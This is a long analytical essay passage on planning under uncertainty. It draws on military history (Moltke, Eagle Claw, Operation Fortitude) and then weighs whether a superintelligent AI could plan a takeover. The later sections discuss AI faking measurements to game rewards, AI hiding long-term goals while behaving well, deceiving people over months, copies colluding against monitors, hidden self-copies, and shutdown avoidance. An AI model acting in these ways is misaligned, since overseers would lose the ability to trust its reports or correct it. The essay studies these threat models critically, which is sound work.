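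An army has more friction than a traveller because every member can add to it. Clausewitz points out that even the least important man in a battalion can hold it up, though on paper the battalion looks like a single machine. Chance can also affect an army anywhere. Fog may hide the enemy, keep a battery from firing or stop a report from reaching the general. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one or leave the cavalry stuck in the mud.

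Clausewitz still saw value in planning, and he devoted the last book of *On War* to war plans. He wanted generals to know about friction without being overawed by it, and not to expect precise results. He thought a determined commander could overcome the obstacles but would wear out his army in doing so. He compared action in war to walking in water, and complained that theorists who had never been in the water could teach people only how to walk on land.

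### Moltke's railways

Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian General Staff in 1857, wrote in *On Strategy* (1871) that a plan of operations doesn't extend "with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main hostile force". His reason was that victory or defeat in a battle changes the situation so much that nobody can foresee what follows. The popular paraphrase, "No plan survives contact with the enemy", is broader than his claim. He put the limit of reliable forecasting at the first major battle, so a plan could still be very useful up to that point, and parts of it might hold afterwards.

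Moltke planned the period before that battle in great detail. *The Operational Leadership of Helmuth von Moltke* (Ohls, 1994) attributes his success mainly to superior management. His staff worked out in peacetime how to call up, supply and move the army. When Prussia mobilised against France in 1859, without entering the war, it relied mainly on railways for the first time to bring troops to their assembly areas. Moltke studied what had gone wrong and improved his procedures.

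In his *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria* of April 1866, Moltke considered how railways could make up for Prussia's smaller numbers. Austria had only one railway into Bohemia, and he estimated it would need 45 days to assemble 200,000 men there. If Bavaria joined the Austrian side, its railway to Prague would shorten this by about 15 days. Moltke thought that railway was a greater danger than Bavaria's army of about 40,000, which probably wouldn't be ready before the first battle. Prussia won the war that summer, helped by its rapid mobilisation.

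These calculations were possible because they concerned track, trains and marching men, at a stage when the enemy could do little to interfere. Moltke also thought a mistake in first assembling an army could hardly be corrected during the rest of the campaign. He therefore planned in most detail where he could predict well and where errors would be hardest to undo.

Moltke relied on his subordinates' judgement for the period after the first battle. He had studied the 1859 war between Austria and France, in which commanders on both sides did well when their orders were clear, but generally stopped and waited for new ones when orders were missing or contradictory. Ohls writes that this strengthened Moltke's belief in mission-type orders, which give the aim and leave the method to the officer who receives them.

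A detailed plan can also make it hard to change course. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the German army east against Russia instead of attacking France. His chief of staff, Moltke's nephew, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and the army went west. People later disputed whether the railways could have carried the army east instead. But the General Staff had stopped updating its separate plan for a war in the east in 1913, so it no longer had an alternative ready.

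### Rules from the Marine Corps

The US Marine Corps developed similar ideas into general rules in two short manuals. *Warfighting* (1997) explains how marines should think about war, and *Planning* (1997, listed as *MCDP 5*) covers how to prepare for action when the future is uncertain.

The first rule is to keep plans simple. Marines can't control the weather or the enemy, but they can avoid creating friction themselves through complicated plans and unclear chains of command. They practise standard procedures so that orders needn't explain routine tasks. They should also prepare for likely contingencies. The U.S. Marine Corps accepts that every operation involves risk, but warns against staking "the entire likelihood of success on a single improbable event". That warning rules out most precise causal chains, at least when a commander has another choice.

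The second rule is to couple the parts of a plan loosely where possible, so that a failure in one part doesn't spread to the rest. Suppose an attack involves ten battalions, each with an independent 95% chance of arriving on time. If the attack needs all ten, it starts on time in only 60% of cases. If any eight are enough, it starts on time in 99%.

Loose coupling gives up some of the benefits of exact timing. Artillery and infantry can achieve more together if the shells stop falling just before the infantry arrives. An amphibious landing needs ships, aircraft and troops to follow a common schedule. A planner may reasonably accept tight coupling for the first hour of such an operation and leave more slack afterwards.

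Plans should also become less detailed the further ahead they extend. *Planning* distinguishes three ways of preparing, according to how uncertain the future is. A commander who is fairly sure what will happen commits people and supplies to a definite plan. When several things could happen, she prepares for the most important ones without committing to any. When she knows too little even for that, she tries to understand the situation and keeps her forces ready for a range of uses.

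For example, a commander who has to cross a river tonight should decide which unit goes first and which boats it will use. For tomorrow, she might sketch one plan in case the enemy retreats and another in case it counterattacks. For next week, she might only store fuel where several routes meet and find out which roads can carry heavy vehicles. A detailed plan for next week would probably be wrong, and her staff might be reluctant to give it up after working so hard on it.

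The fourth rule is to tell subordinates the purpose of a task as well as the task. Suppose a captain has orders to seize a bridge so that the enemy can't escape across the river. When she gets there, she finds the bridge destroyed and the enemy wading across a mile upstream. Because she knows her commander's intent, she can go upstream and stop the crossing without waiting for new orders.

Decentralised decisions make sense when the person on the spot knows more than headquarters and messages take time. But the Marine Corps notes that decentralisation needs good leaders at every level, whereas a centralised system needs, in theory, only one competent person. A captain who misunderstands her commander's intent, or moves into the path of another unit, could make matters worse by acting on her own initiative. This is one reason the Corps wants officers to work together for long periods before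 they fight.

These rules are also meant to exploit the enemy's uncertainty. Marines should try to advance along routes that leave several actions open, so that the enemy can't tell which they will choose. In war, keeping options open therefore makes planners harder to predict as well as protecting them from surprises.

Neither manual has changed much since 1997. A 2018 revision of *Warfighting* only made its wording gender neutral, and the U.S. Marine Corps library lists *Planning* as current. The Corps has replaced its 2010 manual on the steps of planning with a newer edition, *Marine Corps Planning Process*, but it still expects planners to work out what the problem is, decide on a desired state and develop options for reaching it.

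### The dispute over effects-based operations

American officers have disagreed sharply about how far a planner can trace the consequences of an attack. In effects-based operations, an approach the US Air Force developed in the 1990s, planners start from the outcome they want. They study the enemy as a system and look for actions whose effects will spread through it to produce that outcome.

Suppose planners want to bomb a power station. In one chain of effects, the radars lose electricity, the air defences can't find their targets and aircraft can fly safely. In another, people lose their lighting, blame their government and press it to make peace. Engineers can estimate most of the first chain from wiring diagrams and the number of backup generators. The second depends on how millions of people respond, and they might blame the bombers instead.

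In 2008 General James Mattis, the marine who led US Joint Forces Command, banned effects-based operations from his command's training and doctrine work. He argued in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* that the approach assumed "a level of unachievable predictability" and required more knowledge of the enemy than anyone could get. He denied that planners could predict second- and third-order consequences, because an enemy has free will and adapts. He also thought the approach concentrated decisions at headquarters and made orders hard to understand.

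Besides effects-based operations, his ban covered operational net assessment and system-of-systems analysis, two methods his command had promoted for studying an enemy. But he made an exception for what he called closed systems, including power grids, road networks and railways. Effects-based thinking had improved the choice of targets there and encouraged officers to check the results of an attack instead of only counting the damage. He also kept the periodic assessments and the analysis of key points in a network.

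The exception fits the first chain from the power station better than the second, although no wartime grid is completely closed. Operators can repair lines, ration electricity or move a radar to a site with its own generator. A planner can predict the immediate loss of power quite well, but has less reason to trust a prediction about the air defences a month later.

Mattis's main example was Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah in Lebanon. According to a US Army study he cites, supporters of the approach in the Israeli military came to believe precise air attacks on critical systems could immobilise an enemy with little or no need for ground forces. Israeli planners tried to create a "cognitive perception of defeat" in the enemy. Their terminology was so complicated that the thousands of officers who had to carry out the orders couldn't understand it.

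The Lebanon war is good evidence that officers can misuse these ideas, but weaker evidence about whether the ideas are sound. Mattis accepted that Israel's forces performed poorly for several reasons. Unclear orders and neglected training would have caused trouble under any doctrine. Nobody can rerun the war with the same army and a different planning method to see how much each cause mattered.

Several Air Force writers replied that Mattis had attacked a distorted version of the concept. In Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009), the retired Air Force officer Jeffrey Hukill wrote that the original concept never promised complete knowledge or full predictability. He quoted Air Force doctrine's statement that prediction could never be "a perfect science in a world of complex systems". The doctrine also recommended mission-type orders and left the choice of weapons to the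 lowest appropriate level.

Hukill blamed Joint Forces Command for bundling the concept with a simplified form of systems analysis and with operational net assessment, which was supposed to provide near-perfect predictive awareness. The Air Force had objected, mostly out of public view. Hukill therefore wanted officers to return to official doctrine, under which planners set the outcome first, link actions to it and check progress along the way.

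Hukill's quotations show that the written doctrine of the time was more careful than Mattis implied. They are weaker evidence about the original idea, because he says the Air Force didn't explain it well in doctrine until 2004, and joint doctrine followed two years later. Officers had been making up their own versions since the early 1990s. Both men could be right, because Mattis was responsible for the version his command had been teaching.

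Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate effects used as goals from effects used as predicted steps in a causal chain. A commander who wants a city's water supply working can make that the desired effect, try something, measure the water pressure and adjust. This is a closed-loop plan, and Mattis also wanted constant feedback in war. A commander who bombs a bridge because she expects its loss to set off a coup five steps later is relying on a precise causal chain.

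The Air Force side also fairly criticized relying on improvisation. Mattis had said that 30 years of fighting had taught him to "improvise, improvise, improvise". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It* (2008) reported airmen's view that an effects-based approach could have helped prevent the debacle in Iraq after 2003, because planners would have had to state the outcome they wanted. The American commander had planned only for the main phase of combat. Someone who adapts well to each day's events can still get a bad outcome if nobody has thought about what the final result should be.

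### How much weight doctrine deserves

Doctrine is better evidence than one general's opinion because many officers contribute to it and soldiers can die if it is wrong. Prussian staff officers and American marines fought very different wars, yet both came to prefer orders that explain the aim and leave room for judgement.

They didn't reach this view independently, though. The first quotation in *Warfighting* is Clausewitz's remark that simple things are difficult in war, and Moltke also admired him. Some of their agreement therefore comes from reading Clausewitz.

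Writers on doctrine also choose their own examples, and they have used the same wars to support opposite conclusions. Mattis cited the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo war of 1999 as cases where precise air attacks alone had proved ineffective. Air & Space Forces Magazine cited both wars as evidence that effects-based operations work. In its account, attacks on Iraq's electricity grid shut down the country's air defences faster than destroying every radar would have, and attacks on valuable targets made the Serbian government give in. But a ground campaign followed the bombing in Iraq, and the Serbian government was also under diplomatic pressure, so each side can find support in the record.

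Each service also has an interest in the result. The magazine said the Air Force had originated the concept and that it suited the speed, range and precision of aircraft. It warned that abandoning the concept might limit what the Air Force could contribute. Mattis was an infantry officer, and the principles he wanted to restore were close to those in the Marine Corps' manuals. In Armed Forces Journal, Hukill complained that service loyalties had shaped many arguments for and against the concept.

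Agreement across services is more informative for that reason. In 2021 the US Air Force added to its basic doctrine mission command, its version of giving the aim and delegating the method. Air commanders had traditionally preferred more central control, so they had less institutional reason to adopt the idea than ground forces did. Even so, some reasons for delegating apply mainly to large organisations whose members can't share everything they know.

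### Eight helicopters for Operation Eagle Claw

On 24 April 1980, eight American helicopters took off from an aircraft carrier in the Arabian Sea to help rescue 53 hostages in Tehran. They had to fly about 600 nautical miles in darkness to a desert landing site, where transport aircraft were waiting with fuel and soldiers. The mission needed at least six working helicopters to continue from there.

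One crew abandoned its helicopter in the desert after a warning of a possible crack in a rotor blade. Another turned back when its instruments failed in a cloud of dust. Six reached the landing site, but one had a hydraulic fault that made it unsafe to continue. With five usable helicopters, the commanders called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a transport aircraft, and the fire killed eight servicemen.

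Suppose each helicopter had an independent 80% chance of being usable at the landing site, a figure chosen only for illustration. A force of six would have had all six usable only 26% of the time. The two spares would have raised the chance of having six usable helicopters to 80%, and two more would have raised it to 97%.

The helicopters also had to cross the same dust. Suppose instead that half of all nights are dusty, and that a helicopter is 95% reliable on a clear night and 65% reliable on a dusty one. Its average reliability is still 80%, but the odds change.

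| Helicopters launched | Chance of six usable, independent failures | Chance of six usable, dust on half of nights |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The shared risk, like snow that delays buses and trains together, raises the odds of success for a force without spares but makes spares less useful. If the commanders could have waited for a clearer night, a reconnaissance flight that found the dust in time could have been more useful than another helicopter.

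The official review, led by Admiral James Holloway, concluded that a planner without constraints would probably have asked for at least ten helicopters. The carrier could have taken a few more. The review also found that secrecy had affected almost every part of the mission. Secrecy had limited how widely the planners shared weather information, and the whole force never rehearsed together. The pilot who turned back didn't know that the air was clear at the landing site, and might have kept going if he had.

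Secrecy was a sensible aim, because a warning to the guards in Tehran could have ruined the mission. But protecting it made other kinds of failure more likely. The planners went without extra helicopters, a weather flight and a full rehearsal, since each would have given the Iranians another chance to notice something. The review group thought the planners could have accepted somewhat more risk of detection.

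The failure alone doesn't show that choosing eight helicopters was unreasonable. If each helicopter was 80% reliable, a force of eight would still fall short one time in five. More helicopters wouldn't have guaranteed the rescue either, because the force still had to refuel, hide near Tehran for a day, enter the embassy, get the hostages to the helicopters and fly them to an airfield that other troops had seized. If each of those five stages had a 90% chance of success, the whole mission would have had a 47% chance with eight helicopters and 57% with ten.

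The planners did include one important safeguard, a minimum number of helicopters for continuing the mission. They set the number before take-off and planned to make the decision at a point from which the force could still leave Iran. This rule stopped the mission before a shortage of helicopters could strand soldiers and hostages in Tehran, but it couldn't prevent an accident during the withdrawal.

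### The long deception of Operation Fortitude

A long and elaborate deception can nevertheless work. In Operation Fortitude (1944), the British and Americans tried to mislead Germany about where they would invade Europe. They feigned a threat to Norway, but their more important aim was to convince German commanders that the main landing would come in the Pas-de-Calais, where the sea between England and France is narrowest. After landing in Normandy on 6 June, they tried to make that invasion look like a diversion. Germany kept strong forces in the Pas-de-Calais for weeks, waiting for a second invasion.

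The deception was easier because many Germans already expected an attack there. *Battlefield Deception*, a US Army manual from 1988, calls this Magruder's principle, which holds that it is generally easier to strengthen a belief than to change it. In 1862 the Confederate general John Magruder moved a small force back and forth to make it look large. The Union general facing him already feared that he was outnumbered, and the movements strengthened that fear.

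Fortitude also used many channels at once. The British security service, MI5, controlled Germany's spies in Britain and used some of them to send false reports. One of its double agents, Juan Pujol García, passed on reports from more than 20 invented assistants. Dummy landing craft and false radio traffic suggested that a large army group was gathering in south-east England under General George Patton, whom the Germans respected. German intelligence could miss or doubt some of this evidence and still reach the intended conclusion.

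These channels could have failed together. In the spring of 1944, German secret police seized Johann Jebsen, an intelligence officer who knew that one of the double agents was working for the British. If he had revealed this, the Germans might have reread the agent's reports and begun to suspect the others. The British stopped using that agent for the deception and continued with the rest, and Jebsen apparently never gave the agent away.

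Intercepted messages showed the Allies what the Germans believed, so they could drop or repair a deception that wasn't working. In late May, for example, Hitler told the Japanese ambassador that he expected diversions in several places, including Normandy, before the main attack across the Strait of Dover. The Americans could read the ambassador's reports to Tokyo, so the Allies learned of this before the invasion. Any AI that tried to deceive people over months would need some other way to learn what they believed.

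The deceivers had to revise their story when Patton went to Normandy in July to command a real army, because it was then hard to present him as the commander of an imaginary army group in England. They gave the imaginary army group a new commander and said that Patton had lost the post. They hadn't needed to foresee this change, because they could pass on the new story through agents the Germans still trusted.

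Their goal also left room for error. Fortitude could help if the Germans sent reinforcements late, sent too few or sent them from somewhere else. The operation was detailed, but it didn't depend on a German general giving a particular order on a particular day.

Influencing what people believe is often easier than predicting what they will do about it. In East Africa in the winter of 1940–41, the British tried to convince Italian commanders that an attack was coming in British Somaliland. They hoped the Italians would send troops there and weaken their defence of Eritrea, the real target. The Italians seem to have believed the story, but they responded by withdrawing from Somaliland, which freed troops for Eritrea. Deception planners have since taught that planners should first decide what they want the enemy to do, then work out what he would have to believe to do it.

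Fortitude's effect is hard to measure. The Germans already expected a landing in the Pas-de-Calais, which made the deception easier, but they might therefore have kept many of their troops there anyway. Fortitude is also famous because the invasion succeeded. In 1943 the Allies had tried to hold German forces in the west with Operation Cockade, a series of false threats to invade France and Norway. They used double agents, radio traffic and a real fleet that sailed towards the French coast. The Germans largely ignored it and moved troops out of France that summer, apparently because they believed, correctly, that the Allies weren't ready to invade.

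## Whether unpredictability limits a far more intelligent planner

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the state of every object, and could calculate the entire future with certainty. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no AI could come close to this, however intelligent.

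Laplace's intelligence needs exact knowledge of the present, but every real measurement has limited precision. At the atomic scale, heat and quantum effects add uncertainty that no instrument can remove. In a chaotic system, such as the pinball table described earlier, this uncertainty soon grows until it affects things we can see. Thinking harder doesn't help, because the missing information isn't available to anyone.

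Heninger and Johnson define a superintelligence as something with unlimited cognitive ability, memory and computing power that must still obey the laws of physics. Any limit on it therefore applies to every weaker AI.

Tasks differ in how much room they leave to do better than people. There is none in tic-tac-toe, because most children learn to force a draw. There was plenty in chess, where computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. Planning a pinball's path over many bounces leaves little room for improvement, so a superintelligence would be almost as bad at it as we are. It could still outscore us at pinball by reacting faster or keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

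The argument proves a limit only on detailed predictions of chaotic systems. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might predict a system's statistics better than people can, or find patterns that people have missed. They also admit that it is hard to prove when chaos occurs in systems with many variables, which include most of what a planner would care about.

### Which arguments about AI the ceiling affects

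Heninger and Johnson reject the tone-of-voice story on an AI Impacts page, where they also consider arguments that more people rely on. They think chaos matters most to two of these arguments, one about how far an AI could surpass people and the other about whether anyone could simulate a particular human brain.

Some forecasters treat the computing power needed to simulate a human brain as an upper limit on what a human-level AI would need, since a complete simulation should be able to do whatever the brain does. Published estimates run from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations per second, depending largely on how much detail the simulation includes. If tiny disturbances inside a cell can change what a person does, a simulation that leaves them out will soon diverge from the real brain. Even simple brains are difficult to simulate. Researchers have known how the 302 nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans*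 connect since 1986, but by 2023 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm. Heninger and Johnson think this is partly due to a lack of funding.

They conclude that an AI couldn't credibly threaten to torture exact copies of someone if it couldn't make copies good enough for her to wonder whether she was one of them. Bargains that require predicting another agent in detail also become less plausible. But chaos doesn't rule out speeding up a brain by predicting each nerve cell's next signal, because that needs only very short forecasts.

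The inference from limits on brain simulation to limits on AI is weak, as one reader pointed out. People have travelled to the moon and survived in Antarctica, so their brains must use some reliable method of learning about the world, and a computer could use the same method. If that method needs unpredictability, a random number generator can supply it. Matching what people can do is a different task from copying a particular person, and the AI systems described in earlier sections write software and forecast events without simulating anyone's brain.

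The same reader objected that an AI need not be omniscient to be far more capable than humanity. An AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually clever people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, would be far more capable than us even though it still couldn't predict the pinball.

### Barak and Edelman on long horizons

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman make a related argument about how useful intelligence is. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, and they accept, for the sake of argument, that someone may build an AI that pursues its own strategies over several years. But its opponents would be people using "short-term" AI systems, which do jobs whose results others can soon check, such as writing a program or designing a bridge.

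Barak and Edelman argue that people would lose control only if powerful AIs with long-term goals existed and were much more useful than any other AIs in several important fields. Otherwise, people could use AIs with short-term goals and keep up.

Barak and Edelman doubt that long-term AIs would have this advantage, because forecasts become less accurate further into the future until they are no better than a simple rule of thumb. Past that point, a brilliant forecaster does no better than an ordinary one. They cite Tetlock's advice to spend effort on questions that are too hard for a simple rule but still possible to answer. Intelligence should therefore help most with medium-length tasks.

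Barak and Edelman give the example of a company that can use AI in two ways. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the managers could check whether the share rose. An AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy that pays off only at the end, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only to someone who has worked through a huge number of moves and replies. The board would have to trust the strategy blindly. They see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, in settings where unforeseen events interfere with the calculation.

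The rest of the essay is about training. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a sequence of actions, and each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. It has a 36% chance of getting through 20 actions, but only about one chance in 28,000 of getting through 200. Over long sequences, rewards become too rare to learn from, so Barak and Edelman expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives and saw little reason for such systems to develop long-term goals. GPT-3, for example, learned to predict the next word of human text. It could have made its later predictions easier by writing "blah" repeatedly, but it didn't, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

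### The test scores of Swedish leaders

As evidence that long-range decisions depend less on intelligence, Barak and Edelman cite test results from Swedish men's army entrance examinations.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
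| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors scored higher than the heads of large companies but earned a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

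Heninger and Johnson offer a different explanation on their AI Impacts page, which is that unpredictability reduces the marginal benefit of intelligence, or how much a little more of it improves the result. The skill needed for the best possible performance may not fall, because it is difficult to find good rules of thumb for an unpredictable system and know when to use them. If a chief executive also needs charisma, a company may sensibly accept a less intelligent candidate who has more of it. They add that the length of a task isn't a good measure by itself, because it also matters how chaotic the system is.

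The table also contains evidence for the opposite view, since chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company. Edelman, posting on LessWrong as benedelman, agreed that this might be the essay's weakest point. He said good evidence on how much intelligence helps long-term planning is very hard to find, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty. He added that even if cleverer executives did better, short-term AI might give an ordinary executive the same improvement.

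These occupations differ by less than one standard deviation, so the scores can't show how well a planner far outside the human range would do. Heninger and Johnson doubt that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. They think the essay gives a reason to expect a smaller gap, but not one close to zero.

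### Plans that need no impossible predictions

Another objection is that chaos theory describes the wrong kind of system. Lorenz's model keeps returning to the same range of states, so in the long run its starting point makes no difference. Economies have so far behaved differently, because resources and technology accumulate. Suppose one company grows by 5% in an average year and another by 3%, and luck typically moves each company's annual growth by ten percentage points. The faster company has a 56% chance of being ahead after one year and an 84% chance after 50. In this case it is easier to predict which company will be ahead in the distant future than in the near future, because a small advantage matters more as time passes.

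Barak replied that such a trend is the predictable part of the future, and that a fairly simple rule usually captures it best over long periods because complicated rules are more sensitive to noise. This is a good answer where everyone can follow the rule, as with saving and investing. It is less convincing if one company outgrows another because it keeps inventing better products, since that takes intelligence even though each invention may be a short-term task.

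A good planner can also choose plans that don't depend on impossible predictions. Someone who can't forecast next month's weather can still build a house with a roof. Planners can remove some of the unpredictability too. A pendulum with a second pendulum hanging from it swings chaotically, but shaking its support fast enough can hold it upright. Heninger and Johnson's pinball player also reduces unpredictability by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table.

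Some critics object that the argument from chaos would rule out human planning too. If planning required prediction and the world were mostly unpredictable, people couldn't build cities or run airlines, but they do both. A great deal of planning can therefore succeed despite chaos. How much more a superintelligence could achieve depends on how many useful regularities people have yet to find, and we can't work that out from chaos theory.

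A reader of Barak's blog argued more simply that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, so the essay would have to show that none exists. But the AI also has to recognise that strategy among thousands that merely look good, which makes it vulnerable to the optimizer's curse.

Feedback also helps the people an AI is trying to influence. If the AI gives someone a carefully chosen push and then loses contact with her, she and her friends will keep correcting their own course, and undoing the push takes much less intelligence than planning it. They can also make themselves harder to predict by making some choices at random. The AI would probably have to keep intervening, as Miyoshi and Sun's controller did.

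An AI with no advantage in long-term planning might avoid long-term plans. One critic imagined it breaking into computers, running hidden copies of itself on them and recruiting gullible people to do physical work. These are mostly the kind of technical tasks that Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at. Barak answered that defenders would also have AI to find and fix weaknesses, so the balance needn't shift towards attackers. He and Edelman would like researchers to use short-term AI to produce much more provably secure software, which would also protect against human criminals. This strategy works only if the defenders act in time and their own AI systems do what they ask.

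### Other routes to loss of control

A longer reply to the essay agreed that AI's advantage would probably be greatest in short, well-defined tasks, and was sceptical of stories in which an AI outwits humanity with an intricate plan. But its author thought Barak and Edelman had considered only one reason for AIs to have long-term goals, that people want them to plan far ahead, and he described two others.

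The first starts with an AI that writes software and receives rewards according to how well the software seems to work. It may learn to fake the measurements. When its developers discover this weeks later, they train it not to do it again. It might learn to stop faking measurements, or to fake them only in ways that nobody will discover later. In the second case, the developers have trained an AI that cares about what happens long after the task ends, although they only wanted good software. He guessed that faked measurements had roughly a 40% chance of becoming a significant problem if developers kept using similar methods.

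In the other route, an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal during training. It behaves well because bad behaviour would lead its developers to change the goal. Many different long-term goals would produce the same good behaviour, so the developers couldn't tell from its behaviour which one it had. He estimated about a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem that simple fixes wouldn't solve.

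Edelman, again writing as benedelman, called the second route speculative but plausible. He doubted that an AI could cover up its tampering almost perfectly, and thought companies would react once the failures cost them money. He argued that the essay would be wrong only if hidden goals arose extremely consistently, since otherwise people would still have trustworthy systems to use. His critic replied that this wouldn't help much if people couldn't tell which systems were trustworthy. Edelman agreed that the essay should lower some people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe without ruling it out. The critic's own estimate was already only 10–20%.

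Neither route requires the AI to predict distant events in detail. An AI that waits for a good opportunity has a closed-loop plan.

### What has changed since 2022

The essay's assumptions about training have held up least well. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it widely to train models to reason at length before answering, rewarding them for correct answers that a program can check. Tillman (2026) reports that some models keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they used on any task in training. Training therefore doesn't fix a system's abilities as firmly as the essay suggested, though the extra ability still requires more computing power.

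AI agents can also now complete software tasks that would take a person many hours. This doesn't refute the essay's claim about long horizons, because its "long-term" goals take years and involve many people, and it counts a checkable piece of software as a short-term result. The forecasting results fit the essay fairly well, since the best AI systems have caught up with superforecasters but haven't reliably beaten market prices. But those tests mostly cover short periods, and a group of people with the same tools would probably find it just as hard to beat the market.

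The essay's footnote on chess gives a reason to doubt that teams of humans and AIs will stay competitive. In the 1990s and 2000s, people working with chess programs could beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman knew of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. People may remain useful for longer in business and politics, which are much less predictable than chess.

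Barak now works on alignment at OpenAI, so he has a stake in the question as well as inside knowledge. In *State of AI safety*, Barak (2026) wrote that capabilities were still improving exponentially. In online comments from the same year, he argued that current models basically do the task they receive and don't have lasting goals. AI developers regularly use one copy of a model to monitor another, though a professor wouldn't ask a student to supervise his twin brother's exam. Barak says the monitoring works because the copies don't collude, and that if they shared a hidden goal, a hundred monitors would be no better than one.

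Barak named two developments that would change his view. Researchers might see behaviour that only a persistent goal could explain, one that a model kept whether it was doing a task or checking one. Or developers might replace many separate copies, each with limited information, with a single system that talks to everyone and remembers everything, which he thinks would be a bad idea. He doesn't claim that models are never misaligned, and he describes the future beyond the next few years as extremely uncertain. In another post, he looked back from an imagined 2030 in which things had gone wrong, although he also thought it quite possible that AI would bring a golden age.

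### What helps in almost any future

Unpredictability can also make a planner more dangerous, because the less it can foresee, the more reason it has to acquire resources that are useful in any situation. The farmer who doubted the forecast had reason to plant the crop that paid in any summer, and money is useful in even more situations than a hardy crop. Suppose an explorer knows only that her employer will send her to one of ten places, each requiring different equipment. She should probably keep her money until she arrives, even if prices are higher there.

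Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 applied similar reasoning to AI. A convergent instrumental goal is one that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists Bostrom's examples as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers added keeping one's options open. An AI that only wants to fetch coffee still has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't fetch coffee while off.

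Heninger and Johnson suggest another such goal on their AI Impacts page, which is to make the world more predictable. Anyone who designs or plans something benefits from this, which may be why planned forests, farms and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. An AI that couldn't predict people might therefore try to limit what they can do.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 essay, takes this line of thought much further. It argues that carrying out a plan chosen at random from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal would very probably kill everyone, because such plans are more likely to succeed if they also gather resources and remove potential threats, and people are both a resource and a potential threat. The essay also quotes a listener's account of a debate in which one side thought human extinction would require every step in a chain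 of events to happen, while the other thought this was true of human survival.

Which picture is right depends on how often AIs would adopt such plans. Developers don't choose plans at random, but the essay argues that current training methods are closer to random selection than to producing humanlike plans. If the essay is wrong about this, there may be many routes to disaster but no AI that would choose them.

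### What the power-seeking theorems show

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove part of this argument mathematically. They used Markov decision processes and treated power, roughly, as the ability to reach valuable states. They asked whether most possible goals would give an agent a reason to keep its options open.

In a simplified case, an agent can either let someone shut it down or stay on and choose between outcomes A, B and C. If shutdown counts as a fourth outcome and each outcome has a different value, there are 24 possible rankings. Shutdown ranks highest in six of them, and the agent does best by staying on in the other 18. If staying on gave it 99 outcomes to choose from, it would do best by staying on in 99% of rankings.

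Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains that randomly chosen goals represent our ignorance of what an agent wants, not how developers produce its goals. The worry is that if most goals favour pursuing power, developers can't be very confident that training has removed this tendency from an AI before they release it. Tarsney also notes that the existing theorems rely on fairly specific assumptions, such as that the agent adds up rewards over time.

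*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents would probably pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments establish the third claim.

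The counting example supports his criticism because it shows how often staying on is useful, but not how much harm the agent would do to stay on. Even a small drawback to staying on could change the result if the agent preferred A, B or C only slightly to being shut down. *The Veto Variable* cites a similar conclusion by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, that random desires only bias an agent towards certain choices.

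Thorstad offers less persuasive evidence that language models have better values than the classic stories suggest. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows the model could recognise the moral problem, but a model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with a difficult task.

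Tarsney thinks the claim about power is partly true but may not help us predict much. Suppose an AI can get access to either a bank or a laboratory. Without knowing its goals, we often can't say which would give it more power, so we can't predict its choice. We can predict much more confidently if the AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that would let it achieve almost anything it might want.

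People can also plan robustly. Edelman, writing as benedelman, asked why an AI without superhuman foresight would be more likely to take over the world than an ambitious human group with good short-term AI, since the group would gain from resources and allies in the same way. He suggested that the methods people use to restrain each other, such as coordination and the threat of retaliation, could also restrain an AI, provided it wasn't much more capable than its human-run rivals.

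## Which kinds of AI manipulation remain plausible

An AI doesn't need to foresee everything in order to manipulate people, but some threat models require far more foresight than others. Five questions help to tell them apart:

1. How many events must all happen for the plan to work?
2. Can the AI repeat its attempts?
3. Does it see the result of one move before it makes the next?
4. Does one failure end the effort?
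5. Do other routes lead to the same end?

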